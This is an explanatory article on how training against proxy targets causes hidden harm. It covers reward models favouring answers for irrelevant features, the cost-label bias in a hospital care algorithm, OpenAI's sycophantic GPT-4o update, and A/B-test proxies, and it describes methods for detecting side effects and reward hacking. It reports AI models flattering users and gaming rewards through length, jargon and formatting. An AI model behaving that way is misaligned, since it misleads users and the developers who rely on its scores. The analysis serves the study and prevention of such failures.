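A reward model can also prefer the better answer because of a feature unrelated to its quality. This is visible in some reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives an example in which someone whose presentation went badly gets one sympathetic reply and one clinical one. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but does so because that reply uses bullet points. A language model trained on such verdicts may learn to use more bullet points rather than to be more sympathetic.

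Lai and colleagues compared two reward models with almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks (74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, for example). They trained the same language model with each. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the language model's test scores kept improving in one and collapsed in the other. On HelpSteer3, the reward model behind the collapse gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for the other.

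Across all the reward models tested, pair accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained language model's average test score, depending on the benchmark. Counting a correct verdict only if its reasons were also sound raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96. This contrast seems to rest on about seven reward models with similar accuracies, and accuracy would look like a weak predictor in any group that similar. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them, so the stricter score may partly measure resemblance to a strong model.

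Training a reward model for correct verdicts alone can make its reasons worse. In a 14-billion-parameter model, this training raised accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. When Lai and colleagues instead rewarded the model only when both its verdict and its reasons were right, accuracy reached 76.3% and that share fell to 29.2%.

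Using a larger reward model may also offer some protection. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a language model trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model learned to raise its scores by writing longer answers. Answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. The larger reward model also led to about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics test, but results on coding tests differed by less than 1%.

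Training with a better reward model can still weaken some of a language model's abilities. The table shows how Lai and colleagues' language model changed after training with two versions of an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

| Language model | Competition mathematics | Coding | Precise instructions | General requests | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.6 | 50.8 | 32.0 | 72.8 | 53.9 |
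| Reward model trained on verdicts | 58.3 | 47.4 | 30.3 | 84.3 | 57.6 |
| Reward model trained on verdicts and reasons | 64.2 | 51.5 | 26.9 | 89.2 | 59.7 |

Checking the reasons recovered most of the loss in mathematics and all of it in coding. It gave the best average but the worst score for following precise instructions.

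## When the recorded outcome stands in for the one that matters

Reward models can mislead developers by misjudging which answers people prefer. A model can also fail while accurately predicting its recorded target, if that target isn't the outcome that matters. The classic example is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care.

### Predicting costs instead of illness

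Many health systems run care management programs, which give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programs are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to find the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the most widely used of these algorithms in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (KFF Health News, 2019) identifies the algorithm as an Optum product. The researchers had its inputs and scores, and the later medical records, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk automatically qualified for the program, and doctors considered enrolling those above the 55th.

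The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, and its predictions were well calibrated for both Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients' costs averaged $35,541 and White patients' $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Recorded diagnoses depend partly on how often someone sees a doctor, but measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

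Black patients received less care than white patients for the same illness. With the same number of chronic conditions, they cost $1,801 a year less on average. If each condition costs $2,500 a year in one group and $2,000 in another, a program that admits everyone with predicted costs of at least $10,000 will admit patients in the first group with four conditions but require five in the second. A more accurate model of costs would apply these unequal thresholds more precisely.

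To estimate the harm, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No algorithm could fully achieve this, because the swaps relied on health records from after the prediction.

#### Training on other labels

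A more realistic test was to train new models on the hospital's data and change only the label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
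|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Obermeyer and colleagues describe the three models' predictive performance as notably similar. I think this understates the trade-off. Compared with the cost model, the chronic-condition model captured about 40% more chronic conditions and 27% less of total costs. It also nearly doubled the share of Black patients.

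Doctors corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation of random enrollment among patients with similar scores. The difference was not statistically significant.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company to replace the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

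The new label is still a proxy, because the programs are supposed to help the patients who would benefit most. Health systems assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs, but the study did not test this.

### What followed

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that cost would have passed an ordinary validity check because it is easy to measure and reliable. The health algorithm was relatively easy to fix, since the hospital already had data on illness. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes outcomes that someone could measure but hasn't, such as detailed health needs, from those that nobody can observe, such as true criminal behaviour.

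Developers who can train a model only on a proxy may predict the true outcome better with fewer inputs. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, give the example of a model that predicts arrests in place of crimes. If two people have the same arrest record, the one from a heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences. Adding the neighbourhood to the model improves its predictions of arrests but can worsen its predictions of crime.

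Their theorem implies a simple rule for linear models. Suppose that, with the other inputs held fixed, one more unit of an input goes with an increase of $c$ in the proxy and $b$ in the true outcome, both on the same scale. Adding the input changes the mean squared error on the true outcome in proportion to

$$c^2-2bc.$$

When $c$ is positive, the input therefore helps only if $b$ is more than half of $c$. For example, an input that raises expected arrests by 10 is worth including only if it raises expected offences by more than 5.

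Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They trained two models to predict costs. One used 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic information. At every program size, the smaller model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the following year. It also selected more Black patients.

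#### Language models as analysts

Analysts now ask language models to build risk models, and the language model may choose the target. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether language models choose the right one, partly on the same synthetic data. They focused on a different flaw in the cost label, namely that care management may itself change a patient's costs. To identify patients who need help, a program should predict their costs without enrolment, for example by training only on patients who did not enrol.

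When the prompt gave no hint, none of the 180 healthcare responses from six older models fixed the problem in the code, and only 3 of 150 from five newer models did. 40% of the newer models' responses mentioned the problem but didn't fix it in the code. When the prompt explained how enrolment affects costs and how the program would use the predictions, the newer models' code was right at least 99% of the time.

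The error may matter little in this dataset, because only about 0.9% of the records are for enrolled patients. Zhang and Coston also gave the models cost as the outcome and did not test whether the models would flag it as a poor measure of need. But human analysts may also miss a bad choice of target. In a randomised study that Zhang and Coston cite, 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that the researchers had told the AI agent to favour.

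### When several targets are defensible

Total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions all have something to recommend them, and a health system could also combine them. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, measure how much such choices affect who gets a place. They train one model per target, put the predictions on a common scale and combine them as

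$$\hat y(x)=\sum_k \alpha_k\,\hat y_k(x),$$

where $\hat y_k(x)$ is the prediction for target $k$ and the weights $\alpha_k$ are nonnegative and sum to 1. The patients with the highest combined scores get the places.

In this invented example, four patients compete for two places.

| Patient | Cost score | Illness score | Gets a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.8 | Always |
| B | 1.6 | 0.6 | If cost has more than 53% of the weight |
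| C | 0.8 | 1.5 | If cost has less than 53% of the weight |
| D | 0.3 | 0.2 | Never |

The results for patients B and C depend on the weights, so the "ambiguity" is two patients in four, or 50%. Watson-Daniels and colleagues call A and D stable because each gets the same decision under every choice of weights.

They compared this with the ambiguity that remains when several models predict a fixed target almost equally well. On a subset of the synthetic hospital data, changing the weights on the three targets gave an ambiguity of nearly 5%. Switching among near-equal linear models gave slightly over 2% for total costs and just over 1% for chronic conditions. The comparison is rough, since the paper defines the two measures somewhat differently and the weights range all the way from one target to another. Still, the choice of target may matter more than the choice among models for one target.

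When the program had places for 10% of patients, more than half of those selected would have been selected under any weights. A health system can defend these selections more easily than selections that depend on the weights.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues also searched for the weights that selected the most Black patients, and found them to be 95% on chronic conditions, 5% on total costs and none on avoidable costs. This is close to predicting chronic conditions alone, so most of the gain over the cost model probably comes from changing the label. The search optimised the racial composition of the selected group, so it doesn't establish which weights best measure need.

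### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User approval is another recorded outcome that can differ from the one developers want. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. This tendency to please is called sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

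OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have half the weight of the primary signal, the frank answer has the higher total, 1.10 against 0.95. If they have one and a half times the weight, the flattering answer has the higher total, 1.85 against 1.70. Giving user ratings more weight can therefore lead the model to start flattering people, even if the primary signal stays the same.

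Before the launch, the new version generally did well on offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small random group of users the new version and comparing their behaviour with that of other users. Those who received the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation that could have confirmed their impression. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

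The A/B test was a weak safeguard here. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that had learned from the new reward to earn approval was likely to do well on them. The testers' impressions were less precise but more independent of the training signal.

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had seen that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

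The company then added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some volunteers try certain models before release.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time. The ratings are a plausible cause, but how much they contributed is unknown.

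### Proxy metrics in online experiments

Online companies face the same problem when they run an A/B test for a week or two but care whether users will still be using the product next year. They rely on proxy metrics, short-term measurements such as clicks or likes. Some combine several into a surrogate index, which predicts the long-term outcome from the short-term ones.

Schultzberg's *When Proxy Metrics Break* describes how a proxy can fail at Spotify. A user who likes a song probably intends to come back to it. Teams can raise the number of likes by improving recommendations, but also by enlarging the like button. Schultzberg has seen changes raise a proxy by 20% and barely affect the long-term goal.

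The effect of a change on the long-term outcome has two parts:

$$\Delta Y=\beta\,\Delta S+\delta.$$

Here $\Delta S$ is the effect on the proxy, $\beta$ is the causal effect of the proxy on the outcome, and $\delta$ is the total effect on the outcome that does not pass through the proxy. If $\delta$ is zero and $\beta$ is positive, improving the proxy improves the outcome.

Suppose users who like ten more songs a month are 5 percentage points more likely to stay, mostly because they enjoy the music more. The likes themselves account for only 1 point.

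| Change | Extra likes | Effect through likes | Other effects | Effect on retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better recommendations | 10 | +1 | +4 | +5 |
| Larger button | 10 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Prompts that fill libraries with unloved songs | 10 | +1 | −2 | −1 |

A proxy can be useful for checking a change even if it is a bad target for design. An index fitted to past users would predict a gain of 5 points from each of the three changes. That prediction is correct for the recommendations, even though most of their effect bypasses the likes, because better music raises both likes and retention. The larger button does satisfy the condition, but the predicted gain is five times the true one because the index is based on the correlation between likes and retention, not on the causal effect of likes.

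A surrogate index requires that treatment and long-term outcome be independent given the index, which *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) calls the surrogacy assumption. This means that two users with the same short-term results have the same prospects whichever version they saw. The index also requires comparability, meaning that the relationship between short-term and long-term outcomes is the same in the new experiment as in the data used to build the index. That relationship may also change at higher values. Schultzberg suggests, for example, that further likes may stop mattering once someone has liked hundreds of songs.

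#### How often proxies mislead

Short tests usually get the direction of a long-term effect right. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who largely agreed that effects rarely change sign over time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) found that an index built on two weeks of Netflix data led to the same launch decision as two months of data about 95% of the time. But two months may be too short to reveal harm that builds slowly.

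Reversals are more common when a change affects the quality of content. Facebook removed some quality terms, including one against clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After one month these users were more active by most metrics, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's after three months.

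*Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (Lal, Imbens and Hull, 2026) shows that picking the proxies most correlated with the long-term outcome works worse than estimating the hidden factors behind the proxies. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) instead combines proxies according to how well their effects matched long-term effects in earlier A/B tests. The workshop's experts also preferred to learn from experiments, because active users differ from others in ways no company records. But few platforms have run enough long experiments to do this, and it is often hard to find a proxy that outperforms the short-term version of the long-term metric.

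Schultzberg recommends using several different proxies and checking major changes against the real goal. Spotify often checks by keeping 10% of users on the old version for several weeks after a launch, long enough to measure, for example, six-week retention. That would expose a gain in likes that didn't improve retention, but it might well miss a reversal as slow as Facebook's.

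## How to detect harm to outputs that were not targeted

Before a launch, developers can keep a baseline model trained without the new weights and compare it with the new model on every output they can measure, including those nobody meant to change. Spotify does something similar after a launch by keeping some users on the old version.

### Scoring every objective on every metric

The comparison starts with a table with one row per training or selection objective and one column per metric. This invented example shows the percentage change in error relative to a weather model trained with equal weights. Negative numbers are improvements.

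| Training | Rain | Wind | Temperature | Gale warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, repeated run | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.1 | −1.4 |
| Rain counts ten times | −4.0 | +3.0 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| Wind counts ten times | +1.1 | −0.4 | +0.2 | −1.0 |

Giving rain more weight improved rain forecasts but seems to have harmed wind forecasts. Giving wind more weight did not clearly improve even wind forecasts, because rerunning the baseline with a new random seed changed the wind error almost as much as the extra weight did.

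Repeating the run is worth the extra computation because chance differences between runs can be larger than the effect of a useful change. In *Significance of changes in medium-range forecast scores*, Geer (2015) ran ECMWF's physics-based system twice with only tiny numerical differences. Over a sample of 60 forecasts, two such runs can differ by 1% in error, while many useful upgrades change the error by less than 0.5%.

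The baseline needs the same data and amount of training as the new model, or extra training could mask a side effect. For classifiers, the table should also include the baseline with the weights applied after training, which can beat weighted training on the weighted objective.

Comparing a selection method with random selection on metrics it did not target can reveal harm that is otherwise easy to miss. *HoloCosm* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that shrink a benchmark by choosing a few test items to reproduce the full scores on one metric. It kept 20% of the items and checked the other metrics of the same benchmark, across 15 benchmark set-ups with 85 metrics. Five existing methods did worse than random selection in 70.5% to 97.7% of these comparisons. The study is about choosing test items, but the same kind of comparison would work for choosing models.

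Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, advises researchers to name one primary metric and a few secondary ones before seeing any results, and to report them all. At least one reported metric should measure the decisions people make with the forecasts, since the most accurate forecast is not always the most useful.

The table can't show errors that the new model shares with the baseline. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten AI weather models and found that they shared about 60% of their error variance in forecasts five days ahead.

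### Scorecards by variable, region and lead time

Each column of the table is an average, which can hide local harm. If the error grows by 13% at one of 13 pressure levels and stays the same at the others, the average change is only 1%. Only a breakdown by height could have shown AIFS's weakness in the stratosphere.

Weather centres use scorecards, grids of coloured boxes in which each box compares the new system with the old one for one variable, level, region and lead time. ECMWF's *49r1 HRES scorecard* covers 11 regions, from the northern hemisphere to the Antarctic, and can frame each box where the difference is significant at 95% confidence.

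Breaking results down by lead time can change which model looks best. Garg and colleagues compared ten models and found that the ranking changed as forecasts went further ahead. At some lead times, it also depended on whether they used root mean squared error or anomaly correlation, which measures how well the predicted pattern of departures from normal matches the observed one. They also combined six metrics into one score, and its rankings barely changed under five sets of weights. However, a model with a high combined score could still forecast poorly in one region.

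A scorecard also evaluates each variable separately. Wind and pressure forecasts could each stay accurate but become physically inconsistent with each other, so Garg and colleagues added checks of four physical relationships between variables.

### Checking a whole range of thresholds

An average score can also hide harm to users who act at a particular threshold. A Murphy diagram plots the score at each threshold, averaged over days. For forecasts of the median, a day's score is 1 if the forecast and the outcome fall on different sides of the threshold, and 0 otherwise (up to a constant factor).

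Suppose the wind speed on four days was 6, 9, 12 and 16 m/s. The old model forecast 6, 9, 10 and 13, and the new one forecast 8, 10, 12 and 15.

| Threshold (m/s) | Days on the wrong side, old model | Days on the wrong side, new model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 9.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 14 | 1 | 0 |

The area under each curve is the mean absolute error, which falls from 1.25 to 1.0. The new model is better on average but worse for a sailing school that closes when the wind reaches 7 m/s.

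*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015), which introduced these diagrams, shows that one forecast is at least as good as another under every consistent loss if and only if its curve is nowhere higher. Each of these losses is a weighted average of the curve's values across thresholds. For forecasts of the mean, squared error weights all thresholds equally. The Poisson deviance, a common loss in insurance, weights each threshold $\theta$ by $2/\theta$, so low premiums count for more. In a car insurance example in *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026), a tree-based model did better than the competing model at most thresholds, which supports its better overall score.

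The curves will probably cross. One way to test whether one calibrated model completely dominates another is to check whether their Lorenz curves cross, and *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) reports that in practice they nearly always do. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) compares an optimistic and a pessimistic forecaster of the time until an event. The optimist does better for users whose threshold is below about 6 months, and the pessimist for those above 7. An average over thresholds up to 6 months favours the optimist, while an average up to 12 months favours the pessimist. A crossing matters if anyone uses the thresholds at which the new model is worse.

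A Murphy diagram covers only one forecast quantity. A better curve for the median is no evidence that the 99% quantile is safe.

### Calibration within subsets

Suppose a language model states 70% confidence in each of its answers to 100 medical and 100 legal questions, and gets 60 medical and 80 legal answers right. It looks perfectly calibrated overall because its overconfidence in medicine and underconfidence in law cancel out. Developers should check calibration separately for each group that matters, in both the old and the new model.

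Sometimes nobody knows which groups to check. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) developed a way to find them in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*. They compute a residual for each answer, which is 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong, minus the stated confidence. A small network learns to place questions with similar residuals close together, and the average residual among a question's neighbours estimates the local calibration error. A penalty discourages very small neighbourhoods, which would mostly fit noise. They train the network on one set of questions and measure the calibration error on another.

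The method was applied to 12 language models on four datasets. In 18 of the 48 combinations, the calibration error in the worse of the overconfident and underconfident regions exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. In those 18 cases, the worse region contained 41% of the test questions on average.

The study also found that ordinary recalibration, which adjusts a model's confidence regardless of the question, improved calibration overall but often worsened it on the questions where the model had been well calibrated. Corrections based on the learned map avoided most of this harm.

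The method needs answers that people can mark right or wrong, and it does not show why a region is miscalibrated. It could miss a small group because neighbourhoods have a minimum size. Like any calibration check, it can also miss a loss of information.

### Monitoring a training run

Developers can also look for harm during training if they record a better measure of quality alongside the proxy. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward counted only citations, legal jargon and length. They also recorded a "true" score (1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none) but did not train on it.

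One of their monitors is the correlation between the proxy and the true score over a rolling window of recent outputs. It should be high if better answers earn more reward. The other is the gap between the two gains,

$$G_t=\big[P_t-P_0\big]-\alpha\big[T_t-T_0\big],$$

where $P_t$ and $T_t$ are the smoothed proxy and true scores at time $t$, and $\alpha$ converts true-score units into proxy units. If the proxy has gained 1.5, the true score has gained 0.2 and $\alpha$ is 2, the gap is 1.1. The gap can reveal a drift that the correlation misses. If every output's proxy score rises by 1 while every true score falls by 1, the correlation among recent outputs need not change.

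At the end of training, the correlation was −0.020 and the gap was 1.097. Accuracy on new questions had fallen from 50.0% to 7.2%, mostly because the model stopped giving an answer in the required form. It wrote until it reached the length limit, which may have cut off the answer.

The monitors need a true score for many training outputs, which is expensive when people have to judge them. They also need the true and proxy scores to rise together during the warm-up, the first 10% of training, from which Sahoo and Shenk estimate $\alpha$. This condition looks doubtful in their own run. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, all within the warm-up, accuracy on held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% while the proxy rose.

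The true score was also a poor measure of the collapse because it counts a missing answer as 0 and a wrong one as −1. Based on the accuracy and answer rates, it would have averaged about 0.10 before training and 0.04 afterwards, so the large gap came almost entirely from the rise in the proxy. The experiment used one model and one random seed, so it is better evidence that the monitors can work than of how reliably they work.

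A monitor that resembles the proxy can fail along with it. Sahoo and Shenk built a third score to detect answers that merely looked lawyerly, but it depended mostly on length, which the reward was already increasing. After training, nearly every answer scored near the maximum, so the score could no longer separate good answers from bad.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains models with a judge that has a known bias and measures the gap between its scores and those of an unbiased judge. It also measures the shortcut behaviour directly, and dates the onset of reward hacking to the first step at which both measures pass fixed thresholds. Using both is less likely to raise a false alarm than using the gap alone, but developers have to know which shortcut to look for.

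### When to call an output unchanged

To decide whether an output got worse, developers should choose a margin before they see the results. The margin is the largest change that would not matter to users. With a margin of 1%, they could judge the invented weather model with extra weight on rain as follows.

| Output | Change in error | 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | +0.3% ± 0.4 | −0.1% to +0.7% | Unchanged |
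| Wind | +3% ± 1 | +2% to +4% | Worse |
| Gale warnings | +0.5% ± 2 | −1.5% to +2.5% | Undetermined |

Neither the change in temperature error nor the change in gale-warning error differs significantly from zero. But the temperature interval lies entirely within the margin, while the gale interval includes a 2.5% increase in error. Reporting both as "no significant change" would hide the possible harm to gale warnings. A change of +0.6% ± 0.3, on the other hand, is statistically significant but too small to matter here.

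If only harm matters, the developer can use a non-inferiority test, which requires only the upper end of the interval to be below the margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a margin of 2 percentage points of accuracy for such comparisons and never treats an undecided result as evidence of equality. It recommends a smaller margin for users who would suffer more from a wrong action.

#### How many training runs

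A claim about a training objective has to hold for more than one pair of trained models, so the confidence interval must account for variation between training runs. Testing each model on more examples does not reduce that variation. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) simulated intervals that ignored it. When runs varied a lot, nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 53% of the time.

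They also give a formula for the number of runs needed per method. For an 80% chance of showing equality when two methods really are equal, testing each limit of the margin at the 5% level, it is

$$n \ge \frac{2s^2(1.645+1.282)^2}{\delta^2}\approx \frac{17.1\,s^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ is the margin. Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs.

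The example compares two ways of training an image model to recognise unfamiliar images. The score was the probability that the model ranks an unfamiliar image above a familiar one. With two runs of each method, the average scores differed by less than 0.006, but the test could not show that the methods were equal to within 0.01. The chance of showing this with two runs was only about 3%. With $s=0.008$, the formula gives 11 runs, and a correction for small samples raises this to 12. The estimate of 12 is very uncertain because it relies on four runs, and its 95% interval extends from 4 to 3,542.

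### Many comparisons and rare events

A scorecard with five variables, four levels, 11 regions and ten lead times has 2,200 boxes. If nothing had changed, about 110 would still show a significant difference at 95% confidence, and about half of those would look like harm. These false differences tend to cluster, because chance variations in the weather affect neighbouring regions and lead times together. Geer describes an ECMWF experiment that had to be repeated because of a software bug; in the repeat, a significant effect at a lead time of seven days moved from the northern hemisphere to the southern. He estimates that the chance of at least one false result across three experiments is about one in two.

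Confidence intervals that hold for all comparisons at once must be wider. With 100 comparisons, a simple correction makes them about 1.8 times as wide. The temperature interval would then reach +1.01%, and its verdict would be "undetermined" rather than "unchanged". Correcting only the tests for harm, and treating every output they don't flag as safe, would instead hide more real damage.

*Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (Pohle, Zahn and Lerch, 2026) constructs bands that cover many lead times, variables or locations together. In one example, an economic model whose parameters change over time had a better estimated score than a fixed one at every lead time, starting with a 15% improvement, but the bands supported the improvement only up to the third quarter ahead.

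A developer who claims only that every output passed does not need to correct for multiple testing. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, prove this for non-inferiority tests but show that each test then needs more power. If ten unharmed outputs each have an independent 80% chance of passing, all ten will pass only 11% of the time.

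The number of independent cases is often much smaller than the number of data points. In Krishnamachari's example, a single simulation run that sends a million data packets counts as one experiment. Errors in weather forecasts from consecutive days are also correlated, especially in the stratosphere, so confidence intervals that assume independent errors are too narrow.

Tests on rare events have little power. Suppose the old model warns of 80% of gales and the new one of 70%. With 20 gales in the test data, the new model would miss two more than the old one, which could easily be chance. An 80% chance of detecting the decline would require about 290 gales if the two models' misses were independent. A station with four gales a year would take over 70 years to record that many. Comparing the models on the same gales usually reduces the number needed, and using more stations helps if different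 storms hit them. For many rare events, it will still be correct to report the result as undetermined.

### Errors in the quantity used as truth

The outcomes in the test data may be wrong too. Suppose the true wind is always 10 m/s, but an instrument reads 9 three-quarters of the time and 13 otherwise, so its average reading is correct. One model always forecasts 10 and another always forecasts 9.

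| | Forecast of 10 | Forecast of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error against the truth | 0 | 1 |
| Absolute error against the readings | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Squared error against the truth | 0 | 1 |
| Squared error against the readings | 3 | 4 |

Absolute error against the readings favours the wrong model. Squared error ranks the models correctly, and even the difference between them is still 1. For forecasts $a$ and $b$ and an outcome $Y$, the difference in squared error is

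$$(Y-a)^2-(Y-b)^2=a^2-b^2-2Y(a-b).$$

The difference between two forecasts' squared errors is linear in the outcome $Y$, so measurement errors in $Y$ that average zero cancel out. Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, prove that only Bregman losses, which include squared error, have this property in general. Developers can therefore use measurements with such errors to compare forecasts of a mean reliably, but not forecasts of a median or another quantile.

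Noise still makes differences harder to detect. When Hoga and Dimitriadis compared forecasts of US economic growth made at different lead times, the advantage of the more recent forecasts was clearer with a more precise measure of growth.

The result also requires the errors to average zero given everything the forecasters knew. This condition can fail when the reference comes from one of the competing systems, as ECMWF's analysis does. Developers can repeat the comparison with an independent reference, such as weather balloon data. If the conclusion changes, they can treat it as unsettled.

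### Measures kept out of selection

If developers use the table to choose among weights, its columns become part of the design objective, and the results for the chosen weights become too optimistic. Suppose 20 sets of weights all raise the wind error by 1%, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.5 percentage points. The set that looks best will on average show an increase of only about 0.07%. Developers should therefore measure the chosen model again on data they did not use to choose it.

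Some of the final measures should come from a different source than the metric used for selection, because new data for the same metric will not correct a flaw in the metric. Examples are balloon readings for a model selected on ECMWF's analysis, or expert judgements for a language model selected on user ratings.

### Quantities that nobody measured

All these methods require someone to have thought of the quantity and recorded it. A partial safeguard needs no outcomes at all, because a change in a model can only do harm where it changes the outputs. For any numerical output,

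$$\mathrm{RMSE}_{\text{new}}\le \mathrm{RMSE}_{\text{old}}+D,$$

where $D$ is the root mean squared difference between the two models' outputs. If their soil temperatures differ by 0.1 degrees in this sense, the new model's error can be at most 0.1 degrees larger, even where nobody measures soil temperature. A large difference does not show harm, but it does tell developers where to collect measurements first.

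This limit applies only to errors in the outputs that developers compare, not to effects on people, such as whether flattering answers lead users to make worse decisions. People can sometimes sense a problem that no metric covers, as OpenAI's testers did with GPT-4o. Developers can make this more likely by asking people to read the cases where the old and new models differ most, without telling them which model produced which answer.

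## Selection rules that protect more than one output

Once developers have measured how each candidate affects every output, they need a rule for choosing one. Suppose a weather service has scored three models' errors on rain and wind in comparable units.

| Model | Rain error | Wind error | Plain average | Larger error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

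The service could pick the model with the lowest weighted sum. If rain has a weight of $w$ and wind has $1-w$, A scores $5-4w$, C scores $1+4w$ and B always scores 3.5. A beats B when $w$ is above 0.375, and C beats B when $w$ is below 0.625, so the service would never pick B, whatever the weight.

With a limit, the service first discards every model with an error above 4 on either output, then picks the remaining model that does best on the output it most wants to improve. Only B meets the limit. The limit can also be relative to the current model, for example by allowing no listed error to rise by more than 2%.

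A Pareto search keeps every model on the Pareto front. All three models are on it, so someone still has to choose among them. A worst-case rule picks the model whose larger error is smallest, which is B, with 3.5 against 5.

Whether B is the right choice depends on how harm grows with error. If every unit of error does equal harm, A and C do less harm in total, 6 against 7. If harm grows faster than error, B can be better. An equally weighted sum of squared errors would select B, with 24.5 against 26 for each of the others. The choice of limit also matters, because no model passes a limit of 3.4 and all three pass a limit of 5.

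### When weighted sums miss a compromise

*ParetoChat* (2026) calls options like B "unsupported", meaning they are on the Pareto front but no weighted sum selects them. Whether a front has such options depends on its shape. Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, tried 99 weights on each of two smooth trade-off curves, both running from errors of (0, 1) to (1, 0). On the curve that sags towards zero error, the weighted sums found compromises. On the curve that bulges away from zero, they always selected one of the two ends. The balanced point on this curve has errors of about 0.56 each, so at equal weights it loses to either end, where the errors average 0.5. Minimising the largest weighted error did select points between the ends.

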